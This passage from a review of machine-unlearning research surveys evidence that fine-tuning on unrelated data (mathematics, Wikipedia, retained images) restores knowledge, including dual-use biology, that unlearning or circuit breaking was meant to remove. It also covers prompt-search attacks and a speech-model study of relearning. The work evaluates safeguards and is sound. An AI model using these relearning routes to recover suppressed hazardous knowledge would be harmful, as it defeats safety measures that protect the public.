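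With noise, an error on set 2 carries information about the errors on set 1, because the same displaced weights cause both. With shrinkage, an error on set 2 is just a fraction of set 2's own answer, which carries no information about set 1 if the answers are independent. Correcting that error is as likely to push the outputs for set 1 in the wrong direction as in the right one, and a push in the wrong direction raises squared error more than an equal push in the right direction lowers it.

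Stone and Jupp simulated 100-weight networks with two sets of 50 associations. After forgetting, the error was about $q^2$ per association. Relearning one set raised the error on each association in the other by about $q^2$, roughly doubling it. If the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution and the correct outputs have the same typical size in both sets, a standard result on random matrices gives an average rise of $n_2/(n-n_2-1)$. The table compares this rise with the effect after noise in a 100-weight network.

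| Associations relearned | Error on the others, after noise | Error on the others, after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10% | +11% |
| 40 | −40% | +68% |
| 50 | −50% | +102% |
| 80 | −80% | +421% |

The harm grows quickly because fitting many random associations with few spare weights requires large weights, which have large side effects on other inputs.

The reversal depends on the answers being independent. If both sets follow a common rule, such as a fixed formula relating inputs to outputs, restoring set 2 tends to help restore set 1. Whether restoring set 2 helps or harms set 1 therefore depends on both how the network forgot and what it had learned. Stone and Jupp suggest that if brains resemble these networks, evolution may have favoured forgetting through random drift in the connections over forgetting through decay, although drift makes connections larger on average and so requires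 more energy.

### Random pruning as a mixture of both

Stone and Jupp considered pruning only as a way to remove redundant weights, but their results suggest how random pruning should affect memories. Suppose each weight $w_i$ has a probability $p$ of being set to zero. Its average change is $-pw_i$, the same as if it shrank by a fraction $p$. The change varies around that average with a variance of $p(1-p)w_i^2$. Random pruning is therefore equivalent to shrinkage by a fraction $p$ plus zero-mean noise. The noise is not quite the kind in the derivation, because larger weights receive more of it.

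The expected squared change in a weight is $pw_i^2$. Noise accounts for a fraction $1-p$ of it and shrinkage for the rest, so the change is mostly noise when a tenth of the weights are pruned and mostly shrinkage when nine-tenths are. Together with the two linear results, this suggests that relearning should usually restore other memories after light random pruning and may harm them after heavy pruning.

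At intermediate levels, the outcome depends on how full the network is. If a 100-weight network has learned 80 random associations using the smallest weights that fit them, zeroing half the weights and relearning 40 associations should reduce the error on the other 40 by roughly a fifth. If it had learned only 60 associations, the same treatment should leave the error on the other 20 almost unchanged. The weights would have been smaller before pruning, so pruning would have added less noise, and the benefit and the harm would nearly cancel. A researcher who saw no recovery in the second network could easily conclude that the associations used separate weights, even though they all used the same 100.

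This calculation assumes that relearning can change the zeroed weights. If they stay at zero, the network has to compensate through the surviving weights, and the formulas no longer apply. The formulas also don't apply when researchers choose which neurons to remove, as Lo and colleagues did with location neurons.

### What recovery shows about shared storage

In a linear network, relearning one set of associations can restore another after random noise only if their inputs overlap, which means that the two sets use some of the same weights. But sets can also share weights without this recovery. Two associations with the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each use a separate weight, while two with the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both use both weights. The inputs are perpendicular in each case, so $X_1P_2$ is zero and relearning one association does nothing for the other. A relearning test therefore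 can't distinguish fully separate storage from fully shared storage of this kind.

Removing a weight would distinguish the two pairs, because zeroing the first weight damages only one association in the first pair but both associations in the second, as with the "cat" and "car" patterns described earlier.

Positive recovery can also have an uninteresting cause. If the damage is to something every memory uses, such as a constant term or an embedding layer, retraining on any material may repair it and bring back everything else. The recovered memories would then share weights with the relearned ones only in the way they share them with every other memory. Comparing recovery within a concept with recovery across concepts would help detect this. If relearning some place names restored other place names much more than people's names, repairing a shared component could not be the whole explanation.

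Recovery doesn't require previous learning. In the linear network, relearning set 2 restores set 1 completely if the displacement lies in the row space of $X_2$. Stone used this in simulations of evolution, selecting networks partly for how well they performed on a whole task after learning half of it. Such networks could start with weights that let them learn the whole task by training on half of it, even if they had never learned it before. A never-trained control is therefore valid only if nothing else, such as selection, has already built the material into its starting weights.

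### What fails in deep networks

Hinton and Plaut, Atkins and Murre, and Harvey and Stone all observed the effect in networks with hidden units, so it doesn't require a linear network. However, the derivation assumes linearity, and several of its steps fail in a deep network.

The first is the formula for the error. In the linear network, a displacement $d$ changes the outputs by exactly $X_1d$. In a nonlinear network, this is approximately true for a small displacement if we replace $X_1$ with a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. Stone and Jupp note that linear networks can approximate many nonlinear ones in this way, but that their results may have limited application to some nonlinear networks. Zeroing half of a model's neurons is a large displacement, so the approximation could be badly wrong.

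The claim that relearning projects away part of the displacement fails too. It requires every training step to stay within one fixed space, but in a deep network the sensitivities change as the weights do. Even in a linear network, the steps leave that space if training uses Adam, a popular method that scales the step for each weight separately. Deep networks also have many different sets of weights that give the same answers. For instance, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the output. Relearning may therefore end at a solution far from $w_0$, with set 2 restored and set 1 no better. Harvey and Stone mention this problem and also note that training rarely moves the weights in a straight line.

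The outputs also no longer act as separate networks, because they all share the hidden layers. Sharing could increase recovery, since repairing one hidden neuron may help many outputs. But Hinton and Plaut observed that with enough training, networks tend to use different sets of units for unrelated items, which would reduce recovery.

The assumption that damage adds independent noise to every weight can fail in any network. Unlearning methods target particular facts, and training on new material moves the weights in directions that depend on that material. For such damage, the linear result doesn't guarantee that retraining on some memories will restore others, or even that it won't make them worse.

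Even where the linear approximation works, the expected recovery may be small. In a feed-forward layer with 3,072 neurons, each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. If only the outgoing weights were noisy and facts activated the neurons in random directions, relearning 100 facts would remove about 3% of the error on the others. Real activations overlap much more than random ones, so the recovery could be much larger. But some of that overlap comes from grammar and question format rather than from the facts, so tests of held-out facts in language models also need a never-trained control.

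## Whether fast relearning shows that the knowledge was still there

Networks that seem to have forgotten something often produce it again after a little retraining, and researchers commonly conclude that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. This inference assumes that the model had lost the behaviour, that brief retraining restored it, and that the retraining data could not have taught it. If all three assumptions are true, the restored answers must have come from the weights, the only other source.

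Lo and colleagues' experiment with place names fails on the last point, because they retrained their pruned models on thousands of labelled place names. Later researchers have tried to avoid this problem either by retraining on facts unrelated to the ones they test, or by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the material.

### Practising some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They divided questions about these facts into five sets of 157, retrained the model on four sets and tested it on the fifth. Guo and colleagues used much the same test for facts about athletes.

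Unlearning had targeted all five parts together. If it only taught the model to stop answering questions of this kind, practising 628 of the answers should bring back the other 157. If it erased the answers, practice shouldn't help with those 157, because knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did.

The argument depends on the practised facts $T$ being independent of the answer $Y$ to a held-out question. Retraining produces the new model from $T$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, so if $T$ gives no help with $Y$, any accuracy beyond guessing has to come from $\theta_u$. But if $T$ included the founding year of the United Nations and a statement that the World Health Organization was founded three years later, the model could work out the second date without remembering it. To limit such inferences, Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from one of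 their datasets and divided another by subject area.

They define complete removal as

$$I(\theta_u;Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it had begun in 1949 and that the model had gone through the same training and unlearning with that date in its texts. Removal is complete if nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which of the two dates the model had originally learned. The definition makes sense only for facts that are practically impossible to guess.

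Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They adjusted each one so that it cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. Their measure of success was the recovery rate,

$$\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}} .$$

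For facts learned in ordinary training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, a model with no knowledge would score 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or 79% of the original's margin over chance, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

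To check the independence assumption, Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people in an extra round of training. A model that had never been taught these birth years scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after training on the rest. This is close to chance, especially since it was the best result from several training settings, so training on some birth years taught the model almost nothing about the others.

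The birthdays came back after RMU, but their recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model remembered nearly all the birthdays, those models did barely better than the model that had never learned them. The test can therefore come out negative, which makes the positive results more convincing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a late round of training are superficial and easy to reverse. The fictional authors in TOFU were also added late, so experiments with them may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for ordinary knowledge.

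The historical dates had no such control, because the model had already learned them in ordinary training. If a model has retained roughly when the United Nations was founded, it can use that to narrow down the founding date of the World Health Organization. Some of the recovered answers may therefore be inferences from knowledge that unlearning was supposed to leave intact.

### Models that never saw the forgotten material

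Comparison with a control model that never learned the forgotten material can replace the assumption that the retraining data is independent of that material. If the retraining data teaches something about it, the control should learn it too. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the forget set as the gold standard, but says that retraining modern language models takes too much computation. Small image classifiers take little enough computation to retrain that the comparison is practical.

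*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane images. The 500 were atypical aeroplanes, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A network trained without 500 typical images still labelled them almost perfectly, so there was no lost accuracy to recover.

On the atypical images, this control scored just under 50%, and further training on the retained images made almost no difference. Several unlearning methods also brought the original network down to around 50%, but the same further training raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The retraining data included none of the forgotten images, so the difference must come from the network's earlier training on them.

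The control had already learned the retained images well, so retraining probably changed it less than it changed the unlearned networks. A stricter control would also go through the unlearning procedure. Still, damaging and repairing a network that had never seen these aeroplanes seems unlikely to bring it to 100%.

Another common test did not detect the surviving traces. It uses a network's errors to predict whether an image was in the training data, and for most of the unlearned networks its accuracy was little better than chance. For SCRUB, one of the methods whose forgotten images came back almost completely, its accuracy was 51.6%. Ebbinghaus similarly failed to recognise lists that he could still relearn faster than new ones.

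Recovery was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues retrained on new images instead of the retained ones. This is consistent with the earlier result for linear networks, where relearning old material helps other memories, on average, at least as much as learning new material does.

The effect also appeared on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, but that result is less clear because the network had not properly forgotten the images before retraining. SCRUB left its accuracy on the forget set at 85.7%, compared with 67.5% for the control. Retraining raised the network's accuracy to 93.4%, while the control's fell to 63.5%.

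The closest equivalent for language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove texts about dual-use biology (research that could also serve harmful purposes). They compared the models trained on filtered data with one trained on all the data and then given circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations on an unwanted subject.

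Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid the circuit breaking. As in the image experiment, the same retraining affected a model that had learned the material differently from one that had not. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on texts about the removed subject, the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

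These filtered models are useful controls for relearning speed because they show how long a model takes to learn the subject from text. But the filters were designed to remove too much rather than too little, and they removed some harmless biology. If that biology makes the subject easier to learn, the filtered models would learn it too slowly, and other models' speed advantage in relearning it would look larger than it is. Filtering caused no overall loss of ability outside biology.

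### When retraining teaches the test

Retraining may teach a model to do better on the test even when the data contains none of the forgotten facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU's fictional authors were created, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. After training on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, the model answered held-out questions about them significantly more accurately.

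Feng and colleagues attribute this to misleading regularities in the data. For example, an invented author's name may hint at a birthplace, or the correct options may share a style. The training and test sets may also have covered the same invented authors, which would be a simpler explanation. The data has ten questions about each author, so this would happen if the researchers split it by question instead of by author.

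Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset showed almost no such effect, so each dataset needs its own control. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Boglioni and colleagues reported such a control.

O'Brien and colleagues examined how well models can score without knowing the subject. On their main test, a set of 1,273 four-option biology questions, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. The table compares the filtered and unfiltered models on these 405 questions and on the rest.

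| Training data | All questions | Guessable from the options | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models scored well above the 25% expected by chance, even on the harder questions. They may have picked up some of the material elsewhere or found other clues. Either way, chance is the wrong baseline for this test, because a model that had lost all knowledge of the subject could plausibly score about 40% on the full set.

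O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter on almost 99,000 documents containing such questions, after removing any that might teach the subject. Accuracy on the harder questions rose by about 2 percentage points in both models, so familiarity with the format explained very little of the gap between them.

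O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false information about the subject to the final phase of training, expecting the filtered models to become even less knowledgeable. Instead, the documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text about biology, even if false, helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, retraining on almost any text from the right field could make a model that never knew the answers appear to recover some of them.

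Prompts may inject information too. Researchers sometimes search for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500\text{ bits},$$

while specifying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430. In principle, then, the prompt could contain the answers. But capacity alone doesn't show that it did. In the attack they were criticising, the search used fewer than ten questions, so the answers to all the others would still have had to come from somewhere.

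### Retraining on something unrelated

Retraining on text from a different field is less likely to teach a model the answers to the test. In 2026, a researcher retrained six unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. The original model had scored 73.2% on the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used. The version unlearned with RMU scored 28.1% before the mathematics retraining and 69.5% after it. The general knowledge score fell slightly, from 62.5% to 59.2%.

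Mathematics problems can't teach virology, and the score after RMU is far above what a model would get by always choosing the longest answer, so it is strong evidence that RMU left most of the knowledge in the weights. The result is less clear for some other methods. After one variant of NPO, for example, the score rose only to 44.3%, which a model could reach by exploiting clues in the answer options.

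Unlearning with gradient difference had damaged the model so badly that it scored at chance on both general knowledge and biology. Training on mathematics brought both scores back to about 54%. The researcher thought this might reflect general improvement rather than recovered biology. But unless clues in the answer options explain the gain, even a general repair would show that the biology knowledge had survived, since the mathematics could not have supplied it. It would not show that unlearning had specifically hidden biology, because the method had damaged almost everything else too.

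### What counts as losing or recovering an answer

Whether a model appears to have lost or recovered knowledge can depend on how researchers score its answers. Feng and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers both by the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and by the probabilities it gave to the full wording of each option. Retraining returned unlearned models to about their original score by letter but not by wording, especially after NPO. A model may thus learn to pick the right letter again without becoming much more likely to produce the answer itself.

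The format also affects whether a model seems to have forgotten in the first place. In another test, Feng and colleagues measured how short a prompt could be and still elicit each answer. NPO made answers harder to elicit when the model had to choose a letter but easier when it had to write the answer out.

The experiment with six Llama models also tested an intervention that removed a direction from the models' activations instead of retraining them. The researcher read what the models wrote when they gave newly correct answers after this intervention. The reasoning supported the answer in only 40% of these cases after RMU and 47% after a related method. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the answer, was incoherent or offered no support.

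These figures alone probably understate how real the recovery was, because unlearning had left the models bad at explaining even answers they had never lost. Only 63% and 60% of the answers that the same models got right both before and after the intervention had supporting reasoning. Recovered answers were therefore about two-thirds to three-quarters as likely to have good reasoning as these other correct answers. A smaller check after retraining on mathematics found a similar pattern. Judging the reasoning was subjective and the sample was small, but a benchmark score alone would have counted every recovered answer as recovered knowledge.

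### Restoring the habit of answering

An unlearned model may still hold a fact but have learned not to give it in reply to a certain kind of question. Retraining could then bring back the fact by getting the model to answer such questions again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests this with TOFU by making a model forget ten authors and then testing whether it can give their full names. The researchers retrained the model either on other facts about the same authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

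Retraining on name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names much more effectively than retraining on facts about the authors whose names were forgotten. In one case, the names had been unlearned with gradient ascent, which makes the original answers less probable. Facts about the forgotten authors then restored none of the names even after long retraining, while name questions about other people restored some of them after only a few updates.

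An answer counted only if it contained the author's exact full name. A model is very unlikely to guess a name such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" or to learn it from questions about someone else, so the names almost certainly survived unlearning. Retraining seems to have repaired the model's way of responding to this type of question. In terms of the earlier example with neurons A and B, it may have weakened the change to B that was cancelling the fact and left A's contribution unchanged.

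*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also found that meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about wizards did. However, this result used a looser measure, which counted how many words the new answers shared with the original model's. An improvement in general fluency could have raised that count without restoring any particular fact.

Deeb and Roger's design relies on this kind of habit, because training the model on some answers can recover others only if one mechanism suppresses them all. They warn that their test might miss facts that an unlearning method had hidden separately, each in a different part of the model. Recovering a fact is therefore stronger evidence that it was still there than failing to recover it is that it was gone.

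An unlearning method that seems to last may still leave the knowledge in the model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge unlearned with a method called JensUn++ did not return when researchers retrained the models on material they were supposed to keep. The method may have erased the knowledge or only hidden it from this kind of retraining. Deeb and Roger found hidden knowledge in a model designed to resist retraining, whose accuracy they restored after trying a wider range of training settings.

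### Which weight changes slow relearning

A model's weights might explain why it relearns slowly. Siddiqui and colleagues first measured the Euclidean distance $\|\theta_u-\theta_0\|$ between the weights after unlearning, $\theta_u$, and the original weights, $\theta_0$, for each unlearning method. The methods whose forgotten images came back most easily had moved the weights only slightly. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better.

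They also mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_u ,$$

and measured the network's accuracy as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected, and a straight path leads back to the original without passing through worse networks. SCRUB's network was connected to the original in this way. The control trained from scratch was not, because accuracy collapsed partway along the path. The same was true of some of the more resistant methods.

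The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning better than the drop in accuracy between the two networks did. One method, CBFT, created a large drop without moving the weights very far, and networks relearned the forgotten images more easily after CBFT than after methods that moved the weights further. Adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the network on the retained images worked well, with accuracy on the forget set at 45.8% after unlearning and 58.6% after relearning. Some of this rise may be general repair, since accuracy on new test images also rose, from 86.0% to 89.6%.

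The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. The method that explicitly maximised distance lost its advantage in a larger network, although Siddiqui and colleagues had not adjusted its settings for that network.

As a general rule, distance has an obvious flaw: enough random noise will move any model a long way and make it useless. Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether unlearning had changed the weights that mattered most for the forget set. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

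$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon},$$

where $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure how active the weight's input is on the forget and retain sets, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A large weight whose input is active mainly on the forget set has a high $F$ and a low $R$. If $D$ contains the squared change in every weight, the alignment score is

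$$\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

This measure is high when the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set and not on those that matter for the retain set. The table shows the averages for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column is the rise in extraction strength on the forget set after retraining on both sets.

| Method | Distance moved | Alignment score | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
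| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.315 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.318 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.205 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.637 |
| Pochinkov and Schoots' pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.113 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.102 |

The difference between these two cosines can't be more than 1, so the published scores must be on a different scale. This doesn't affect their order. Chen and colleagues' pruning moved the weights about a third less than Pochinkov and Schoots' method did, yet the model relearned slightly less after Chen and colleagues' pruning. NPO and RMU moved the weights by nearly the same distance, but the rise was three times as large after RMU.

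Chen and colleagues found that relearning correlated more strongly with alignment than with distance. This held without their own pruning method, with correlations of −0.74 for alignment and −0.10 for distance. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation for distance was slightly positive, at 0.13.

However, the alignment score mostly separates pruning from ordinary training. Among the four training methods in the table, those with higher scores allowed more relearning, although a higher score should predict less. The scores are so close together that this order may not be meaningful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure distinguishes poorly between such methods. Their results support a narrower claim, that large changes concentrated on the right weights resist relearning better than small changes spread over the whole model.

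### From presence to location

Fast relearning is good evidence that knowledge was still present if a never-trained control learns the same material more slowly. The evidence is stronger if the retraining contains nothing about the facts tested and the answers are hard to guess. By these standards, the evidence is strong for the aeroplanes in Siddiqui and colleagues' study and for the names of TOFU's fictional authors. It is fairly strong for the biology knowledge that returned after training on mathematics.

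"Present" here means that the weights contain information that helps produce the answer, even if they don't contain the whole fact in a usable form. A partial trace could make relearning much faster without being enough to answer a single question.

None of this shows where the knowledge is stored, as Deeb and Roger's hardest test illustrates. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to make the model unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, even though the weights originally trained on them had not changed. Retraining the model on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

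The experiment confirms that retraining can reveal knowledge known to be in the weights. But the recovered score of 83% doesn't show that the birthdays were in the first half. The score could have been the same if training had put them in the second half and unlearning had blocked them in the first. The researchers knew the location only because they controlled which layers could change.

Slow relearning is equally weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. An edit to weights that the model uses only on the forget set can survive retraining on other text, whether the edit erased the fact or only cancelled it. Suppose a fact is stored in neurons that are active on all kinds of text, and unlearning cancels it with neurons that are active only on the forget set. Retraining on other text would leave the cancellation in place, so the model would seem to have forgotten the fact permanently even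 though the original neurons still held it. Likewise, SimNPO's resistance to leaking phone numbers in LACUNA did not show that it had changed the right weights.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models relearned a forgotten language unusually fast. Here too, speed alone did not show where the trace was stored, and the researchers had to swap layers between models to link the advantage to the early layers.

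## Relearning a forgotten language in speech models

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues did this layer swap in *Lost but not erased* (August 2026). They based the training of their speech recognition models on the experience of children adopted into a new language.

### Children who lose their first language

Children adopted abroad usually stop hearing their birth language abruptly. Within a year or two they speak the new language about as well as their classmates, and as adults they report no memory of the old one. Brain scans suggest that the brain keeps some trace of it. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language* (2014), Pierce, Klein and colleagues studied children who had left China at about 13 months old, on average, and had heard only French for more than 12 years. When these children listened for differences between Chinese tones, they used the same region of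 the left hemisphere as people who spoke both Chinese and French. French speakers who had never been exposed to Chinese used a region in the right hemisphere.

In what amounts to a savings experiment, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017, *Early development of abstract language knowledge*) trained 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea and 29 matched Dutch controls to distinguish three Korean consonants that resemble a "t". Both groups were equally bad at first, but the adoptees improved faster, especially in the first half of the 10 to 12 days of training. They recognised no more Korean childhood words than the controls did (46% against 48%), so remembered vocabulary doesn't explain the difference. An earlier study of students who had been learning Korean for about two years found no such advantage for adoptees, perhaps because the advantage fades once everyone has had enough practice.

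The usual explanation for such traces is a critical period, a biologically timed stage when a child's brain is especially receptive to language. In people, the effects of biology are hard to separate from those of learning one language first. A neural network doesn't mature, so any trace in it must come from learning.

### Training the adoptee models

The speech models have a 12-layer encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and a six-layer decoder, which turns the vectors into text. Plantinga and colleagues trained them on English, French and German, using about 1,000 hours of recordings in each language. In their main example, they trained an adoptee model on German for 8,400 updates. It then got 13.8% of words wrong, compared with 6.2% for a fully trained German model. They then switched the recordings and the vocabulary to French, kept all the weights and continued training.

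The researchers compared this model with two controls. One was trained only on French. The other was trained on English and then French, so it had also changed languages but had no exposure to German. The second control helps to separate memory of German from any general benefit of changing languages early.

Speech models usually finish training with smaller and smaller steps, which could preserve a trace of an earlier language by keeping the weights from changing much. The researchers left out this phase, but the steps grew over the first 12,000 updates. The adoptee models therefore learned German with smaller steps than they later used for French, which should, if anything, have made the traces of German easier to overwrite.

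To track how much German was left, the researchers connected the encoder, as it trained on French, to the decoder of a German model. After 4,000 updates on French, this combination predicted 25.9% of the next tokens correctly. The decoder scored 25.4% when it received shuffled sounds, so by then its predictions depended almost entirely on the preceding text. In French, the adoptee model eventually scored 93.6%, against 93.7% for the French-only model. The German result shows that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but the encoder may still have contained information about German in a different form.

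### Traces in the early layers

Plantinga and colleagues looked for such information in two ways. First, they froze each model and trained a simple classifier on each encoder layer to identify the German phoneme (speech sound) at each moment. The classifiers did best in layers 5 to 8, so the researchers called these the phonemic layers. Classifiers did better on the adoptee model than on the French-only one in layers 1 to 4 and, to a lesser extent, in layers 5 to 8, but not in the last four layers.

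The researchers repeated this for all six ways of switching from one of the three languages to another. In both the early and middle layers, the comparison between adoptee models and controls that had switched from a third language gave a p-value of 0.016. That is the lowest value the test can give with six comparisons ($1/2^6$), so the adoptee models must have done better in all six.

The second method, representational similarity analysis, compares how two models organise the same sounds. For each model, the researchers measured how similar its vectors were for every pair among 500 German recordings. They then checked whether pairs that were similar in one model were also similar in the other. The scores are scaled so that 0 is the similarity between a French-only and a German-only model, and 100 is the similarity between two models of the same language. The adoptee model's early layers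 still scored about 8.3 for similarity to German models (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.7), while the later layers showed almost no trace of German.

However, the English-then-French control, which was never trained on German, scored 6.3 (2.4 to 10.2). Most of this trace may therefore consist of sound patterns that English and German share. On average, the trace peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 training updates on the first language and was slightly weaker after 8,400.

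### How much faster the models relearned German

The researchers then retrained the models on German and counted the steps each needed to predict 70% of tokens correctly. The adoptee model needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the English-then-French control (10.9% to 14.8%). The intervals reflect variation between models trained from different random starting points, but each condition had only a few such models, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

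For every 1,000 steps the French-only model takes, the adoptee model takes 857 and the control about 983. Learning English first therefore saved less than 2%, and nearly all of the adoptee model's advantage came from having learned German. In the similarity scores, however, the control had about three-quarters of the adoptee model's trace, so these scores seem to be a poor measure of whatever speeds up relearning.

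The savings are also modest. The adoptee model needed about 86% as much training as a model with no German, so most of its German was either gone or of no help in relearning.

### Swapping layers between models

To find the source of the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged parts of the encoder between adoptee and French-only models:

1. They took one group of layers (the early, middle or late ones) from each model and put it in the other. This produced two hybrids, each with most of one model and a few layers of the other.
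2. Two separately trained models can represent the same sounds by different patterns of activity, so the transplanted layers didn't fit. The researchers froze everything except the first and last fully connected parts of the transplanted layers, and trained those parts on French for 2,000 steps.
3. They retrained both hybrids on German and compared how long each took to reach 70%.

Comparing the hybrids with each other, instead of with intact models, helps cancel out any harm done by the swapping itself. Each of the three swaps also serves as a control for the other two, much as removing random neurons does in an ablation.

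The gap between the two models was smallest after the researchers swapped the early layers. The paper's abstract says the advantage disappeared, while its introduction says only that the swap removed "a significant fraction" of it. The text doesn't give a figure for the remaining gap.

Even a gap of zero wouldn't mean that the whole advantage came from the early layers, because the swap moves them from one model to the other. Suppose the advantage is 14 points and is the sum of the three groups' contributions. The table shows the mostly adoptee hybrid's lead in two cases.

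| Layers swapped | Early, middle and late layers contribute 7, 4 and 3 points | Early layers contribute all 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Early | 0 | −14 |
| Middle | 6 | 14 |
| Late | 8 | 14 |

If the early layers produced the whole advantage, the French-only model that received them should have ended up 14 points ahead of the adoptee model. If the gap only closed, the simplest explanation is that they produced about half of it. The rest could come from later layers or from the decoder, which also trained on German and stayed in place.

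The layers' contributions may not add up like this. The adoptee's early layers might help only when combined with its own later layers. The swap would then remove the advantage from both hybrids, because the early layers would be necessary for the savings but not sufficient. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing each hybrid with a French-only model that had received layers from another French-only model.

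The experiment locates the advantage in a group of four layers containing millions of weights, but it doesn't show whether a few neurons in those layers carry the trace or all of them do. The layers where the trace survived also may not be where the model originally stored most of its German, since French training may have overwritten the later layers more thoroughly. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports this pattern in image networks, where the higher layers changed most when a network learned a second task. Freezing the lowest layers hardly affected how well the network learned that task, so learning it required little change to them. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because every layer above depends on them. The two explanations are compatible, and the layer swap doesn't test either.

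### Could the adaptation blur the result?

The 2,000 steps of adaptation might erase some of the German trace, since the weights they change are in the layers being tested. The effect is probably small, because the traces in the early layers had already survived much longer training on French, in which every weight could change.

A poor fit between the layers is harder to rule out. Research on "model stitching", which joins parts of different networks through a small trained connector, shows that good performance after such training doesn't prove that the parts fit well. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that connectors trained for accuracy can feed the later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive, and the network still gives the right answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully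 stitched even clustered random noise into image classifiers. A hybrid could likewise recover its French while its layers fit together badly for German.

Comparing two hybrids only partly solves this. Suppose a bad fit adds 500 steps to both. The adoptee hybrid then takes 1,357 steps and the other 1,500, so the advantage falls from 14.3% to 9.5% even though the trace is just as strong. If new early layers disrupt a model more than new late layers do, the advantage would shrink most after the early swap, no matter where the trace was.

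One could check this by swapping early layers between two German-then-French models and adapting them in the same way. Both hybrids would still have early layers that had learned German, so if they lost their advantage over French-only models treated the same way, the procedure would be the cause. Balogh and Jelasity's preferred connector would also help, because it makes the transplanted layers' output as close as possible to what the next layer normally receives, without training on the task.

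The classifiers and the similarity scores also point to the early layers, and neither depends on a swap. This makes the conclusion more plausible than the swap alone would, although the similarity scores don't track relearning well.

### When savings fade or reverse

Traces of a first language don't always show up as better performance. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained models on English speech and then on Japanese or French. Models that had trained longer on English tended to lose more of their ability to tell English sounds apart, while those with the least English training improved at this as they learned the second language. But Koga and colleagues measured how well the models could still distinguish English sounds, not how fast they relearned them, so the results don't conflict with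 savings.

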